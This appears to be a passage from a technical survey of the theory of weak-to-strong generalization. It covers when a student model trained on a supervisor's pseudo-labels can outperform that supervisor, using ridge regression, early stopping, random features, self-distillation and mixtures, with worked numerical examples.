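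These experiments provide little evidence about how often two models with such different features can both represent a realistic target. By the paper's description, the true function has a variance of only about 0.0003, so a model that always predicts zero would have about that much excess risk, compared with about 0.002 for the supervisor with 1,201 labels and a noise variance of 0.01. Both models can represent the true function "almost perfectly" because it is almost zero. The experiments confirm how noise passes from one model to the other, but they do not test the assumption that makes a small overlap harmless.

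### Which errors can the student express?

The same principle applies when the supervisor's errors come from poor features and not from noisy labels. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compare a student trained on pseudo-labels with the same student trained on the true labels. Their main theorem states that the average squared difference between the two students' predictions is approximately

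‖P_s(I − P_t)y‖²/n_s

Here y contains the true labels for the student's inputs. The student never sees these labels. The matrices P_t and P_s keep only the label patterns that the supervisor and the student, respectively, can produce from their main features. The supervisor's error is therefore (I − P_t)y, and applying P_s keeps the part of it that the student can express. The rest of the error does not affect the student's predictions on new inputs.

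The theorem requires each model's features to divide into two groups. The main features must behave almost the same way in the training sample as in the population. The others must be weak or spread thinly over many directions, and they act as an additional ridge penalty in the formulas for P_t and P_s. These matrices therefore combine the effects of the feature map, the explicit penalty and this second group of features.

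Xue and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an example in which the label y has variance 1. The student has a feature equal to y. The supervisor's best feature is a corrupted version,

√η · y + √(1 − η) · z

where z is unrelated noise with variance 1 and η sets the quality of the feature. The best coefficient on this feature is √η, so the supervisor predicts

ηy + √(η(1 − η)) · z

The supervisor's excess risk is 1 − η. The student has no feature that generalizes and correlates with z, so it learns only ηy, and its excess risk is (1 − η)². For η = 0.6, the supervisor's risk is 0.40 and the student's is 0.16. The student removes the noise but inherits the supervisor's undersized coefficient on y, because it can express that error. The student's risk is the square of the supervisor's, as in the early-stopping results for supervisors with too few features.

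In this example, the student also fits its pseudo-labels almost perfectly. Besides the useful feature, it has more weak random features than the square of the number of examples. It uses the random features to reproduce the supervisor's z errors on its training inputs, but their combined effect on a new input is close to zero. Researchers call this benign overfitting. The proof that an unpenalized student copies its supervisor does not apply here, because the student has far fewer training inputs than dimensions. So a student can agree with its supervisor on every training example and still be more accurate on new inputs.

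Xue and colleagues' expression measures how much the student loses by training on pseudo-labels instead of true ones, so a small value does not guarantee a gain. A student with no useful features loses nothing, because it would perform badly with either set of labels. The expression predicts a gain only when the student would do well with true labels and the supervisor makes substantial errors that the student cannot express.

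### When different features make the student worse

Whether the supervisor's errors average out depends on which inputs the student sees. *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2026) studies what happens when the pseudo-labelled inputs differ from the supervisor's training data. Its example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Most photographs show a cow on grass or a camel in the desert, and a minority show either animal against an unusual background. Let η_ℓ be the share of the minority group in the supervisor's labelled data, η_u its share in the student's pseudo-labelled data, and η_test its share in the test data.

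In their linear model, the animal's features determine the label, and both models have them. Each model also has features that combine the animal with its background. The true function does not need these combinations, but an unpenalized model uses them to fit noise. Let p be one plus the number of background features that the supervisor uses. Let m be the squared distance between the two groups in those features, divided by the variance within a group.

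The results are simplest if the student's background features are unrelated to the supervisor's and pseudo-labels are unlimited. Apart from a common factor, the excess risks are

- Supervisor: p + (η_test − η_ℓ)² m
- Student: 1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)² m

If the two training sets have the same minority share, the student's second term vanishes and the student always outperforms its supervisor. If the shares differ, that term remains no matter how many pseudo-labels the student has.

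It arises because the student cannot represent the supervisor's background features and replaces them with their average over the student's inputs. The noise the supervisor fitted in the background features partly cancels the noise it fitted in the animal features, but only at the mix of backgrounds in the supervisor's training data. When the student's inputs have a different mix, the student fits the part that no longer cancels as if it were information about cows and camels.

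Liu and colleagues consider the case η_ℓ = 0.4 and η_u = 0.1, with equal groups in the test data. The formula then predicts no gain when m is above 12.5(p − 1). With p = 2 and m = 20, the supervisor's risk is 2.2 and the student's is 2.8. The student's risk would be 1.0 if its inputs had the same minority share as the supervisor's.

The difference in features that lets the student discard noise also makes it sensitive to changes in the data. A student with the supervisor's own features would not have this problem, because it would copy the supervisor exactly, whatever the mix of its inputs.

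The predicted failure on balanced test data may not hold, because the formula counts only the variance of the background features within each group. If the groups are two separate clusters, the distance between them adds variance to the training data, which helps the supervisor estimate the effect of the background. If we include this variance in the example above and assume that the student's own background features do not identify the group, the supervisor's risk becomes about 2.07 and the student's about 1.31. The student then gains, although still less than with matching data.

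Experiments on four image datasets support the weaker claim that the gain shrinks when the supervisor's and student's data have different proportions. Liu and colleagues kept the pretrained vision models frozen and trained only a classifier on top. When the supervisor's and student's data both had the dataset's original imbalance, the average gain was positive on all four datasets. Making only the student's images more balanced reduced the gain, even though balanced data are usually desirable. When the supervisor's data were balanced, more balance in the student's images increased the gain.

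Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that does not require group labels. After the usual training, the student trains again on the examples it predicts most confidently, with a loss function less sensitive to wrong labels. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor's data were imbalanced and the student's were balanced, the confident examples included fewer from the minority group, which brought the student's data closer to the supervisor's mix.

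## Can a student gain with exactly the supervisor's settings?

In the gains described so far, the student differed from its supervisor in ridge penalty, training time or features, but a student can gain without any of these differences. With the same features and penalty, it still applies a filter to the supervisor's coefficients, and that filter can remove more error than signal.

### The same penalty twice

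Suppose the inputs are isotropic, σ² = 1 and γ_t = 1/3, so the best supervisor penalty is 1/3. Both models use a penalty of 0.1. The supervisor shrinks its coefficients too little and has an excess risk of about 0.365. With unlimited pseudo-labels, the student divides each of the supervisor's coefficients by 1.1, which lowers the excess risk to 0.330.

The student doesn't need more data than its supervisor either. If there are 500 dimensions and both models train on 1,500 examples, Moniri and Hassani's formula gives the student an excess risk of 0.328. This is slightly lower than with unlimited pseudo-labels, because a penalty of 0.1 is too small and the limited sample increases the average shrinkage of the student's coefficients from 9% to 12%.

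The result depends on the penalty that the two models share. With unlimited pseudo-labels, the excess risks are:

| Penalty of both models | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.460 | 0.444 |
| 0.10 | 0.365 | 0.330 |
| 0.20 | 0.317 | 0.307 |
| 0.25 | 0.308 | 0.317 |
| 0.33 | 0.303 | 0.346 |

The student gains at every shared penalty below about 0.23. Between 0.23 and 0.33, the supervisor's coefficients are still too large, but applying the same shrinkage again makes them too small by more than they were too large.

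Under Moniri and Hassani's theorem, a student can gain with exactly the supervisor's settings, because the supervisor's own penalty often lies inside the range of student penalties that produce a gain.

### Self-distillation

Researchers studied students with the supervisor's settings before anyone used the term weak-to-strong generalization. In self-distillation, a student learns from the predictions of a supervisor with the same architecture, usually on the same training inputs. Researchers had found that the student was often more accurate than the supervisor on new data, although it had received no new information about the task.

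Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, gave the first theoretical analysis of self-distillation. They studied fitting a nonlinear function with a penalty on its squared size, and proved that each round of self-distillation further limits the number of basis functions the solution can use. A few rounds can therefore reduce overfitting, but more lead to underfitting.

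The isotropic example shows the same rise and fall. Suppose each student becomes the supervisor of the next, and every model uses a penalty of 0.1 and has unlimited pseudo-labels:

| Model | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| Original supervisor | 0.365 |
| First student | 0.330 |
| Second student | 0.315 |
| Third student | 0.314 |
| Fourth student | 0.324 |
| Fifth student | 0.343 |
| Sixth student | 0.367 |

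The third student is the best of the chain, and the sixth is worse than the original supervisor.

Training on the supervisor's own inputs works better than training on fresh ones, as it does with an unpenalized supervisor. The first student's excess risk is 0.312 when it trains on the supervisor's inputs.

When the input variances are unequal, applying the same ridge penalty twice can keep more of the signal than a single penalty that removes as much noise. After two rounds with penalty λ, the fraction of a coefficient that remains in a direction of variance v is (v/(v + λ))², which falls more steeply as v decreases than the single-round fraction, v/(v + λ). In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 0.01, the target equals the first input, and an unpenalized fit has an excess risk of 0.10 from noise in the second. If both models use a penalty of 0.02 and train on inputs with these variances,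 two rounds keep 96% of the signal coefficient and a ninth of the noise coefficient. A single ridge fit would need a penalty of 0.08 to remove as much noise, and would keep only 93% of the signal coefficient.

The supervisor's excess risk in this example is about 0.0115 and the student's is about 0.0027. The best single penalty gives 0.0050, so the student also beats an optimally tuned ridge supervisor. This is consistent with the proof that no student can beat a posterior mean, which assumed a signal equally likely to point in any direction. Here the signal lies in the high-variance direction, which favors the steeper filter.

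Dang and colleagues cite a related result by Lecoiu and colleagues (2026) for inputs whose covariance matrix has s "spikes", or unusually prominent directions. After s rounds of self-distillation, the model performs as well as the best estimator that shrinks each direction separately. But that result favors a different penalty in each round, so it does not show that equal penalties are best.

Wu and colleagues apply the weak-to-strong theorem from their theory of one-pass training to self-distillation. The student has the supervisor's architecture, so its feature variances fall at the same rate as the supervisor's, k^(−α). Under the theorem's assumptions, the ratio of the student's error to the supervisor's shrinks as N^(−2/(2α + 1)), where N is the supervisor's number of true labels. For α = 2, ten times as many labels cut the ratio to about 40% of its previous value, ignoring constants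 and logarithms.

This corollary requires the two models to share only their architecture. The theorem behind it uses the number of pseudo-labels that gives the student the best stopping point, and the student's step size is set separately from the supervisor's. Training length can therefore still differ between the two models, so the corollary does not show that a student with identical settings gains.

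A student can still gain when it trains for the same length of time as its supervisor. In the two-direction example, suppose both models stop at τ = 20. The supervisor has learned 18% of the noise coefficient and nearly all of the signal, so its excess risk is 0.0033. The student learns 18% of the noise that the supervisor learned, and its excess risk is about 0.0001.

### No penalty and full convergence

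In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi give both models the same features and train them to convergence, with no penalty or early stopping. They show that the student can still gain if it has fewer pseudo-labels than dimensions.

The student's smallest-norm solution is then a projection of the supervisor's coefficients:

β_s = Pβ_t

The matrix P projects β_t onto the span of the student's n_s inputs. These inputs have to be fresh because the supervisor in this analysis also has fewer examples than dimensions, so β_t lies in the span of the supervisor's inputs, and a student trained on those same inputs would recover β_t exactly.

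#### Isotropic inputs

When the inputs are isotropic, the projection keeps a random set of n_s directions out of d. The student's error is

β_s − β* = P(β_t − β*) − (I − P)β*

The two terms on the right are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. On average, P keeps a fraction n_s/d of the squared length of any fixed vector, and I − P keeps the rest, which gives the earlier formula for the student's risk. Subtracting that from the supervisor's risk gives

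gain = (1 − n_s/d)(R(β_t) − ‖β*‖²)

A random projection therefore helps only when the supervisor is worse than always predicting zero. For example, let ‖β*‖² = 1, σ² = 1 and γ_t = 0.8. An unpenalized supervisor has an excess risk of 4.0, and a student trained on half as many inputs as dimensions has 2.5. The student improves on a supervisor with identical settings, but always predicting zero would give an excess risk of 1.0.

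Zeinalpour and Najafi state that a gain "cannot occur" with isotropic inputs unless there is an explicit ridge penalty. This is true for the noise levels they consider. They give each true coefficient a variance of 1, so the signal ‖β*‖² grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the noise variance σ² stays fixed. The supervisor's excess risk is then approximately

(d − n_t) + σ²n_t/(d − n_t)

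This exceeds d, the risk of predicting zero, only if σ² > d − n_t. With 400 dimensions and 200 labelled examples, the noise variance would have to be above 200, but their simulations use 0.5 and 2. If the noise grew with the signal, gains would be possible for isotropic inputs too.

#### Unequal variances

The main result assumes that inputs have variance k^(−α) in the kth direction. The projection then favors high-variance directions. On average, the student keeps a fraction of about v/(v + κ) of the supervisor's coefficient in a direction of variance v, where κ is set so that these fractions add up to n_s. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients by the same formula, so having few inputs acts much like a ridge penalty. For α = 1.8, 400 dimensions and 100 pseudo-labels, the student keeps about 97% of the supervisor's coefficient in the 10th direction, 33% in the 100th and 4% in the 400th.

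With 200 labelled examples and σ² = 0.5, the paper's formulas give the following approximate excess risks:

| Model | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 1.87 |
| Supervisor | 0.91 |
| Student with 200 pseudo-labels | 0.76 |
| Student with 100 pseudo-labels | 0.70 |
| Supervisor with the best ridge penalty | 0.12 |

The student with 200 pseudo-labels uses the same features and number of training examples as the supervisor, and neither has a penalty. Their inputs are sampled the same way, but in separate random draws. The student still removes about a sixth of the supervisor's error. However, a suitable ridge penalty would have removed nearly seven-eighths of that error, so the gain again comes from a badly regularized supervisor.

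With too few pseudo-labels, the student loses too much signal. In this example, the predicted minimum for a gain is about 15 pseudo-labels, and the minimum in simulations averaged over 1,000 trials was about 17. The gain shrinks towards zero as the number of pseudo-labels approaches 400, where the student starts copying the supervisor.

The sign of the gain can depend on whether the decay exponent α is above 2. This is easiest to see for a student with far fewer pseudo-labels than its supervisor had labelled examples:

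1. The supervisor has fitted noise mostly in directions too weak for this student to learn.
2. To the student, that part of the pseudo-labels looks like random label noise. Its variance is the supervisor's noise error, E.
3. An unpenalized model fits random label noise, and with variances of k^(−α) this adds (α − 1) times the noise variance to its error.
4. The student's noise error is therefore about (α − 1)E, which is less than E only if α is below 2.

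This student reduces the noise error by 20% at α = 1.8 and increases it by 20% at α = 2.2. A gain is still possible at α = 2.2, but only with enough pseudo-labels for the student to reproduce more of the supervisor's function.

Zeinalpour and Najafi make this precise in the limit where the numbers of dimensions, labelled examples and pseudo-labels grow in proportion. If α is between 1 and 2, the student gains with any number of pseudo-labels below d. If α is between 2 and 1 + √2 (about 2.41), the student gains only when n_s/d is above a critical value. For α = 2.2 and n_t/d = 0.5, the critical value is 0.084, or about 34 pseudo-labels in 400 dimensions. The simulations gave about 38 at σ² = 0.5. The student's behavior changes at α = 2, but 1 + √2 is only the limit of their proof method, and they partly resolve the cases above it.

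In this limit, the critical value is the same for any nonzero amount of noise. The signal the student loses becomes negligible as the number of dimensions grows, so only the noise determines the sign of the gain. With noise-free labels, the student would lose a little signal and have no noise to remove, so it would be worse than its supervisor at every n_s below d.

The lost signal does matter if the number of pseudo-labels stays fixed while the dimensions increase. In that case, no number of pseudo-labels produces a gain when noise is low and α is between 2 and 2.5.

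The simulations with σ² = 2 look more favorable to the student, but in both of them the supervisor is worse than always predicting zero. The supervisor's excess risk is about 3.6 at α = 1.8, compared with 1.9 for predicting zero, and about 4 at α = 2.2, compared with 1.5. At α = 1.8, the student gained with any number of pseudo-labels. At α = 2.2, the formula predicts a gain below about 4 pseudo-labels, none between 4 and 28, and a gain again above 28. A student with one or two pseudo-labels predicts almost zero for most inputs, which improves on a supervisor this poor.

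#### Random features

In the paper's second model, the labels have no noise, and the supervisor and student each have their own random features. Only some input coordinates carry signal, and the supervisor's errors come from having too few features, as in Medvedev and colleagues. The student trains to convergence.

Equal settings do not produce a gain in this model. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that the student needs more features than its supervisor, but that having more is not sufficient. In an example with 400 input coordinates, 20 of which carry signal, and a supervisor with 16 features, a student with 24 features or fewer never gains. A student with 320 features gains with roughly 45 to 143 pseudo-labels, and again with more than about 650.

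The first range is limited because the student has fewer pseudo-labels than features. With too few pseudo-labels, it cannot recover the signal, and with too many, it fits the supervisor's errors. Above 320 pseudo-labels, the student has too few features to reproduce all of the supervisor's function, and more pseudo-labels only reduce its estimation error. Between the two ranges, the numbers of features and pseudo-labels are so close that an unpenalized fit is unstable.

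Students need extra features only when their supervisors' errors come from missing features. When the errors came from label noise, Dong and colleagues found gains for students with half as many features as their supervisors.

### Logistic regression

Most of these results concern regression with squared error, but Geng, Hansen and Li (2026) study classification in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)*. Zeinalpour and Najafi group Geng et al.'s result with those on early stopping, because the student trains by logistic regression and stops before converging.

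A logistic model with coefficients β predicts the probability of a class as 1/(1 + exp(−xᵀβ)). With unlimited pseudo-labels, a logistic student that learns from the supervisor's probabilities converges to the supervisor's coefficients as training continues. If it learns only from the supervisor's yes-or-no answers, its coefficients grow without limit, but their direction converges to the supervisor's. Either way, the student ends up giving the same yes-or-no answers as the supervisor, so any gain in accuracy must come earlier in training.

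The first gradient step shows how this can happen. For Gaussian inputs with covariance V, a student that starts from zero moves to a multiple of

Vβ_t

The student's step multiplies each coefficient by the variance of its input, so the student begins by favoring high-variance directions. This happens however the supervisor learned, so the supervisor can have the same features, step size and number of steps as the student.

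For example, let the input variances be 1 and 0.1, and let the true class depend only on the sign of the first input. A supervisor with coefficients (1, 1) misclassifies 9.7% of inputs. After one step, the student's coefficients are proportional to (1, 0.1), and it misclassifies 1.0%. With further training, the student's coefficients approach the supervisor's direction and the gain disappears.

This gain also depends on which input carries the signal. If the class depends on the second input and the supervisor's coefficients are (0.32, 1), the supervisor misclassifies 25% of inputs and the one-step student misclassifies 47%. With isotropic inputs, the step does not change the direction of the coefficients, so the student has the same accuracy as the supervisor.

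### Mixing the two models

Dang, Patil and Rinaldo's mixtures of student and supervisor predictions can correct an over-regularized supervisor, which a ridge student alone cannot do. The mixtures weight the student's predictions by ξ, which may be negative, and the supervisor's by 1 − ξ. The two 2026 papers on these mixtures differ in the data the student uses.

In *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, from February, both models train on the same inputs with the same penalty λ. Let β(λ) be the supervisor's coefficients as a function of its penalty. Differentiating the ridge solution shows that a student trained only on the supervisor's predictions has coefficients

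β_s = β(λ) + λβ′(λ)

The student's coefficients are therefore what the supervisor's would be if the penalty doubled and the coefficients kept changing at their current rate. Mixing the two models gives β(λ) + ξλβ′(λ). For small ξ, this changes the supervisor's risk by about ξλR′(λ), where R′(λ) is the rate at which the supervisor's risk changes with its penalty.

If R′(λ) is not zero, some small ξ with the opposite sign to R′(λ) lowers the risk. When the supervisor is over-regularized, R′(λ) is positive, so ξ has to be negative. The argument holds however the data arose and for any squared prediction error, including error on test data from a different distribution. There is no gain where R′(λ) = 0, as at the best penalty.

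This method needs the supervisor's original inputs and true labels. Dang and colleagues use them to estimate the best ξ by generalized cross-validation, which estimates test error from the training data. This requires neither a separate validation set nor refitting the student for each candidate weight.

*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, from July, uses fresh inputs instead, so it does not need the original data. For general covariances, the best mixture beats the supervisor for almost every pair of penalties, including equal ones. It can therefore also correct an over-regularized supervisor. The fresh inputs may come from a different distribution, as long as their covariance matrix has the same principal directions as that of the original inputs. Choosing ξ still requires a small set of true labels.

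The isotropic example shows how much the two methods can recover. Here γ_t = 1/3, σ² = 1, and the fresh inputs are as numerous as the original ones:

| Predictor | Excess risk, both penalties 0.1 | Excess risk, both penalties 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.365 | 0.391 |
| Student, original inputs | 0.312 | 0.625 |
| Best mixture, original inputs | 0.304 | 0.305 |
| Student, fresh inputs | 0.328 | 0.651 |
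| Best mixture, fresh inputs | 0.326 | 0.322 |

A supervisor with the best penalty has an excess risk of 0.303. On the original inputs, the best mixture comes close to that risk even when the penalty is three times too large. The best ξ is then about −1.07. The student is useful even though it is much worse than its supervisor, because the difference between the two models shows how the coefficients respond to the penalty. Fresh inputs show this response less accurately, and Dang and colleagues prove that they are never better than the original inputs in the isotropic setting.

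Dang and colleagues used the same penalty for both models in a test on real data, a set of blog comments with 280 features. They trained the supervisor on 2,619 examples and gave the student 5,240 unlabelled ones. The best mixture of the two models had a lower error than either model alone, even when the student's inputs were replaced with random draws from an isotropic Gaussian distribution. They also prove that a mixture can beat both models in logistic regression.

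Neither method produces a weak-to-strong gain in the strict sense, because the final predictor combines the student with the supervisor, and choosing the weight requires true labels. The two papers show that a pair of identically configured models contains enough information to improve on the supervisor, but a student that sees only pseudo-labels cannot always use that information.

### What has to differ?

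A student can gain without a mismatch, if "mismatch" means a difference in penalty, training time or features. It can gain when both models use the same ridge penalty, and the projection result shows that it can also gain when neither model has a penalty.

Moniri and Hassani prove that a student can compensate for a supervisor's under-regularization. Zeinalpour and Najafi describe this more broadly, as a theory in which asymmetric regularization is the source of the improvement, but the supervisor's under-regularization matters more than the asymmetry.

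This can be proved for a student with the supervisor's inputs and penalty. The formula for β_s above gives its risk as

R(β_s) = R(λ) + λR′(λ) + D

where D is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. D is positive unless the models agree everywhere, so a gain requires R′(λ) to be negative. In other words, a slightly larger penalty would have improved the supervisor. This holds for any data distribution. At a shared penalty of 0.1, the three terms in the isotropic example are 0.3645, −0.0762 and 0.0239, which add up to the student's risk of 0.312.

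The student can gain only if the supervisor is under-regularized, but this is not sufficient, because λR′(λ) must also outweigh D. For example, with the original inputs and a shared penalty just below the optimum, the supervisor is under-regularized, but the student does worse than the supervisor.

The ridgeless results fit the same pattern. The supervisor in the projection example has no penalty, although it needs one because its labels are noisy. If both models share the same features and the supervisor has unlimited clean data and no penalty, the supervisor is already the best model those features allow, so an identical student cannot improve on it.

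The same penalty also affects the two models differently, because only the labels the supervisor trains on contain fresh noise. The supervisor needs a penalty to avoid fitting that noise, but with enough inputs, the best penalty for reproducing the pseudo-labels is zero. A penalty of 0.1 is too small for the supervisor's task but larger than the student needs to imitate the supervisor. The student gains because this penalty makes its imitation imperfect, removing some of the noise left in the supervisor's coefficients.

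## Is a student's strength capacity or inductive bias?

A student can be "stronger" than its supervisor in capacity or in inductive bias. A student with greater capacity has more parameters or can express more functions. A student with a better inductive bias tends to learn functions that suit the task or correct the particular errors its supervisor makes. If capacity explains the gain, the gain should grow with the student's size when nothing else changes, and a student the same size as its supervisor should show none. If inductive bias explains it, changing which functions the student tends to learn should change the gain even when the student can still express exactly the same functions.

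### The case for capacity

The best evidence that a student's strength is capacity comes from random-feature networks. The supervisor and student draw their features from the same distribution and neither is pretrained, so the student has no special knowledge of the task. Medvedev and colleagues conclude that the student can outperform its supervisor "simply due to the size advantage".

In this model, a student must be wider than its supervisor to beat it on average. The supervisor has unlimited clean data, so it finds the best function its M features can express. A student that also has M features can do no better than the best function its own features can express, however it trains. Both sets of features come from the same distribution, so these two functions have the same error on average.

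Width also limits how much a larger student can gain. In the earlier example with 1,024 supervisor features, the supervisor's error was 0.030 and an infinitely wide student's was 0.0009. With 4,096 random features, even the best function a student can express has an error of about 0.007.

But width is not sufficient. The same wide student copies its supervisor if training continues to convergence, so the gain also requires early stopping. Early stopping works here because width changes what the student learns first. If U is the matrix of the student's N random features, training moves its coefficients according to

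dβ/dτ = (UᵀU/N) V(β_t − β)

In a narrow network, UᵀU/N mixes the input directions, so learning the signal also brings in unrelated inputs. As N grows, UᵀU/N approaches the identity matrix, and the student learns each direction separately, at a speed proportional to its variance. The extra features therefore give the student a cleaner inductive bias toward high-variance directions, which helps because the true function lies in those directions.

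The random-feature model in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* separates a student's number of parameters from the set of functions it can express. In the earlier example with 400 input coordinates and a supervisor with 16 features, the formulas predict that a student with 200 pseudo-labels will show a gain if it has between 26 and 94 features, no gain between 95 and 430, and a gain again above 430.

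Features beyond the first 400 add no new functions, so students with 410 and 1,000 features can express the same functions, yet only the larger one gains. Many of these functions fit the 200 pseudo-labels, and the two students learn different ones. Training selects the function with the smallest feature weights, and as the number of features grows, this comes closer to selecting the one with the smallest coefficients on the inputs.

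### The case for inductive bias

Capacity alone does not explain which students outperform their supervisors. A student can outperform its supervisor with exactly the same features and settings, or with half as many features, while a much larger student trained to convergence can end up copying its supervisor.

A smaller model can also have better features than a larger one. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur pretrained networks with 2 and 8 layers on related tasks, froze them, and fitted linear models on top. The 8-layer student outperformed its 2-layer supervisor when pretraining used 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each, but did worse when it used 5 tasks with 250 examples each. The researchers think the simpler network learned better features from so little data, and they conclude that the quality of a model's features should decide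 whether it counts as weak or strong.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues reach a similar view from their theory of one-pass training. They argue that a strong student's features concentrate the task's signal in a few high-variance directions, so a model may be strong for one task and weak for another. When the student's feature variances fall as k^(−1.5), concentrating the signal in 1 direction instead of 10 cuts their bound on the student's error by a factor of about 5.6.

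They also list a slower fall in the variances as a sign of strength, because it lets a model learn more directions. That advantage comes from their analysis of strong supervisors teaching weak students. In the weak-to-strong bound, a slower fall can be a disadvantage, because the student then separates the signal from the supervisor's noise less sharply. With 10,000 true labels, 10 signal directions and supervisor variances that fall as k^(−2), lowering the student's exponent from 3 to 1.1 raises the bound by nearly half, ignoring constants and logarithms.

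A different inductive bias helps only if it favors the right functions. A student biased toward high-variance directions does worse than its supervisor if the signal lies in the low-variance ones, as the examples with exchanged inputs showed. Medvedev and colleagues distinguish a generic bias, which favors some directions over others, from a specialized one, which favors a particular function. A pretrained starting point is specialized, so their quadratic limit does not cover it.

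### When disagreement guarantees a gain

Charikar and colleagues give a condition under which a student's inductive bias is certain to help. Let C be the set of functions the student can express, and suppose that C is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Suppose also that C contains the true function f, and that the student learns the member of C closest to the supervisor's function f_t in squared error. Call this member f_s. Then

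‖f_s − f‖² ≤ ‖f_t − f‖² − ‖f_s − f_t‖²

The last term, called the misfit, is the disagreement between the two models. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least this amount.

The proof considers the triangle formed by f, f_t and f_s:

1. Move a small fraction a of the way from f_s towards f. Since C is convex and contains both functions, the new point is also in C.
2. Its squared distance from f_t is ‖f_t − f_s‖² − 2a⟨f_t − f_s, f − f_s⟩ + a²‖f − f_s‖².
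3. This cannot be less than ‖f_t − f_s‖², because f_s is the closest point in C to f_t. For very small a, the a² term is negligible, so ⟨f_t − f_s, f − f_s⟩ cannot be positive. The angle at f_s is therefore at least 90 degrees.
4. In a triangle with such an angle, the square of the opposite side is at least the sum of the squares of the other two. The opposite side runs from f_t to f, which gives the inequality.

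The theorem does not imply that disagreement always helps. If the supervisor is exactly right, the student's error equals its disagreement with the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues confirmed this by swapping the two networks' roles, so that the model with better features became the supervisor. The student's loss then closely matched the disagreement.

The theorem also does not favor the largest possible C. A larger set is more likely to contain the truth, but it is also more likely to contain the supervisor's function, in which case the student copies it. The earlier isotropic example illustrates this. The true coefficients have length 1, and an unpenalized supervisor has an excess risk of 0.50 and coefficients of length 1.22. Suppose the student has unlimited pseudo-labels and a limit on the length of its coefficient vector:

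| Maximum length | Contains the truth? | Disagreement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | No | 0.950 | −0.154 |
| 0.50 | No | 0.525 | +0.066 |
| 0.80 | No | 0.180 | +0.166 |
| 1.00 | Yes | 0.051 | +0.133 |
| 1.10 | Yes | 0.016 | +0.086 |
| 1.23 or more | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The theorem applies to the last three rows, where the gain is at least as large as the disagreement. In the first row, the student and supervisor disagree most, and the student performs worse. The useful limits exclude the supervisor's function without excluding too much of the truth.

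If C misses the truth slightly, a weaker guarantee remains. Let ε be the error of the best function in C. The same geometry gives

gain ≥ disagreement − 2√(disagreement × ε)

so the student is certain to gain if the disagreement is more than four times ε. Charikar and colleagues prove a related bound for a limited number of pseudo-labels. Its extra error terms shrink only as the fourth root of that number, so halving them takes 16 times as many pseudo-labels.

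The exact inequality failed in one test on real data, which used features from pretrained networks to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. For all eight supervisors, the student's error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the disagreement. With the best supervisor, that difference was 0.90 and the student's error was 1.07. The supervisor with the smallest difference still produced the best student, so the formula was useful for choosing between supervisors.

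### Without convexity or containment

Most classifiers violate the convexity assumption. They turn scores into probabilities with a softmax function, and the average of two such classifiers is usually not a classifier of the same form. Xu and colleagues prove a version of the inequality that requires neither a convex C nor a C that contains the truth. It covers all Bregman divergences, which measure error with a convex function φ:

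D(a, b) = φ(a) − φ(b) − ∇φ(b)ᵀ(a − b)

Squared error corresponds to φ(a) = ‖a‖². Another choice of φ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals the usual cross-entropy loss minus a term that does not depend on the model's predictions.

Their result concerns averages over the randomness in both models' training. For squared error, expanding the supervisor's error around the student gives

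average gain = E‖f_t − f_s‖² + 2E⟨f_t − f_s, f_s − f⟩

Many different supervisors could have produced the same student. Let f̄ be their average, weighted by how likely each one is given the student. Once the student is known, f_s − f is fixed, so f̄ can replace f_t in the last term. The size of that term is then at most

2√(E‖f_s − f‖² × E‖f_s − f̄‖²)

The average gain is at least the average disagreement minus this amount. If the student equals f̄, the amount is zero and the gain equals the disagreement. This proof requires the student to be close to the average of its possible supervisors, rather than requiring the truth to lie in C as the geometric proof did.

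That condition is sufficient but not necessary. A ridge student with unlimited isotropic inputs multiplies each of its supervisor's coefficients by the same number, so the supervisor can be recovered from the student's coefficients, and f̄ equals f_t. In the example above, the best ridge student gains 0.167, but the bound guarantees only that it is no more than about 0.305 worse than its supervisor.

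Xu and colleagues also use the bound to argue that a gain is easier to obtain with a larger student. In their example, the student is a random-feature ridge model with fewer pseudo-labels than input dimensions, and the supervisor's coefficients vary randomly around a mean with variance B. As the number of student features grows, the student approaches f̄ and the disagreement approaches B(1 − n_s/d), which guarantees a gain. They note that a larger student does not necessarily gain more, and that in this example the gain settles at its minimum.

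This is weak evidence for capacity because the supervisor is so poor. The inputs each have variance 1/d, and the length of the mean coefficient vector stays bounded as d grows. The mean therefore contributes almost nothing to the supervisor's predictions in high dimensions, and the rest is noise. Always predicting zero would improve on the supervisor by B, more than the student does.

### Could the supervisor have done as well alone?

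Retuning the supervisor can separate some of these explanations. In this test, the supervisor keeps its true labels and features but gets the best penalty or stopping time. If its error is then as low as the student's, better tuning would have been enough to produce the gain without the student. If the student is still better, it contributed something the supervisor lacked. For a fair comparison, both models should have their best settings, or their settings should be chosen using the same set of true labels.

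Applied to examples from the earlier sections, the test gives these excess risks:

| Example | Supervisor | Retuned supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized supervisor, ridge student | 0.500 | 0.303 | 0.333 |
| No penalties, student with few pseudo-labels | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Same small penalty, unequal variances | 0.0115 | 0.0050 with ridge, 0.0003 with early stopping | 0.0027 |
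| Optimal penalty, student with a well-aligned feature | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.089 |
| Few random features, very wide student | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.0009 |

In the first two rows, the student only corrects poor tuning. Whether that is also true in the third row depends on which tuning methods the supervisor may use. The student does better than the supervisor would with the best ridge penalty, but the supervisor could have done better still by stopping its training early.

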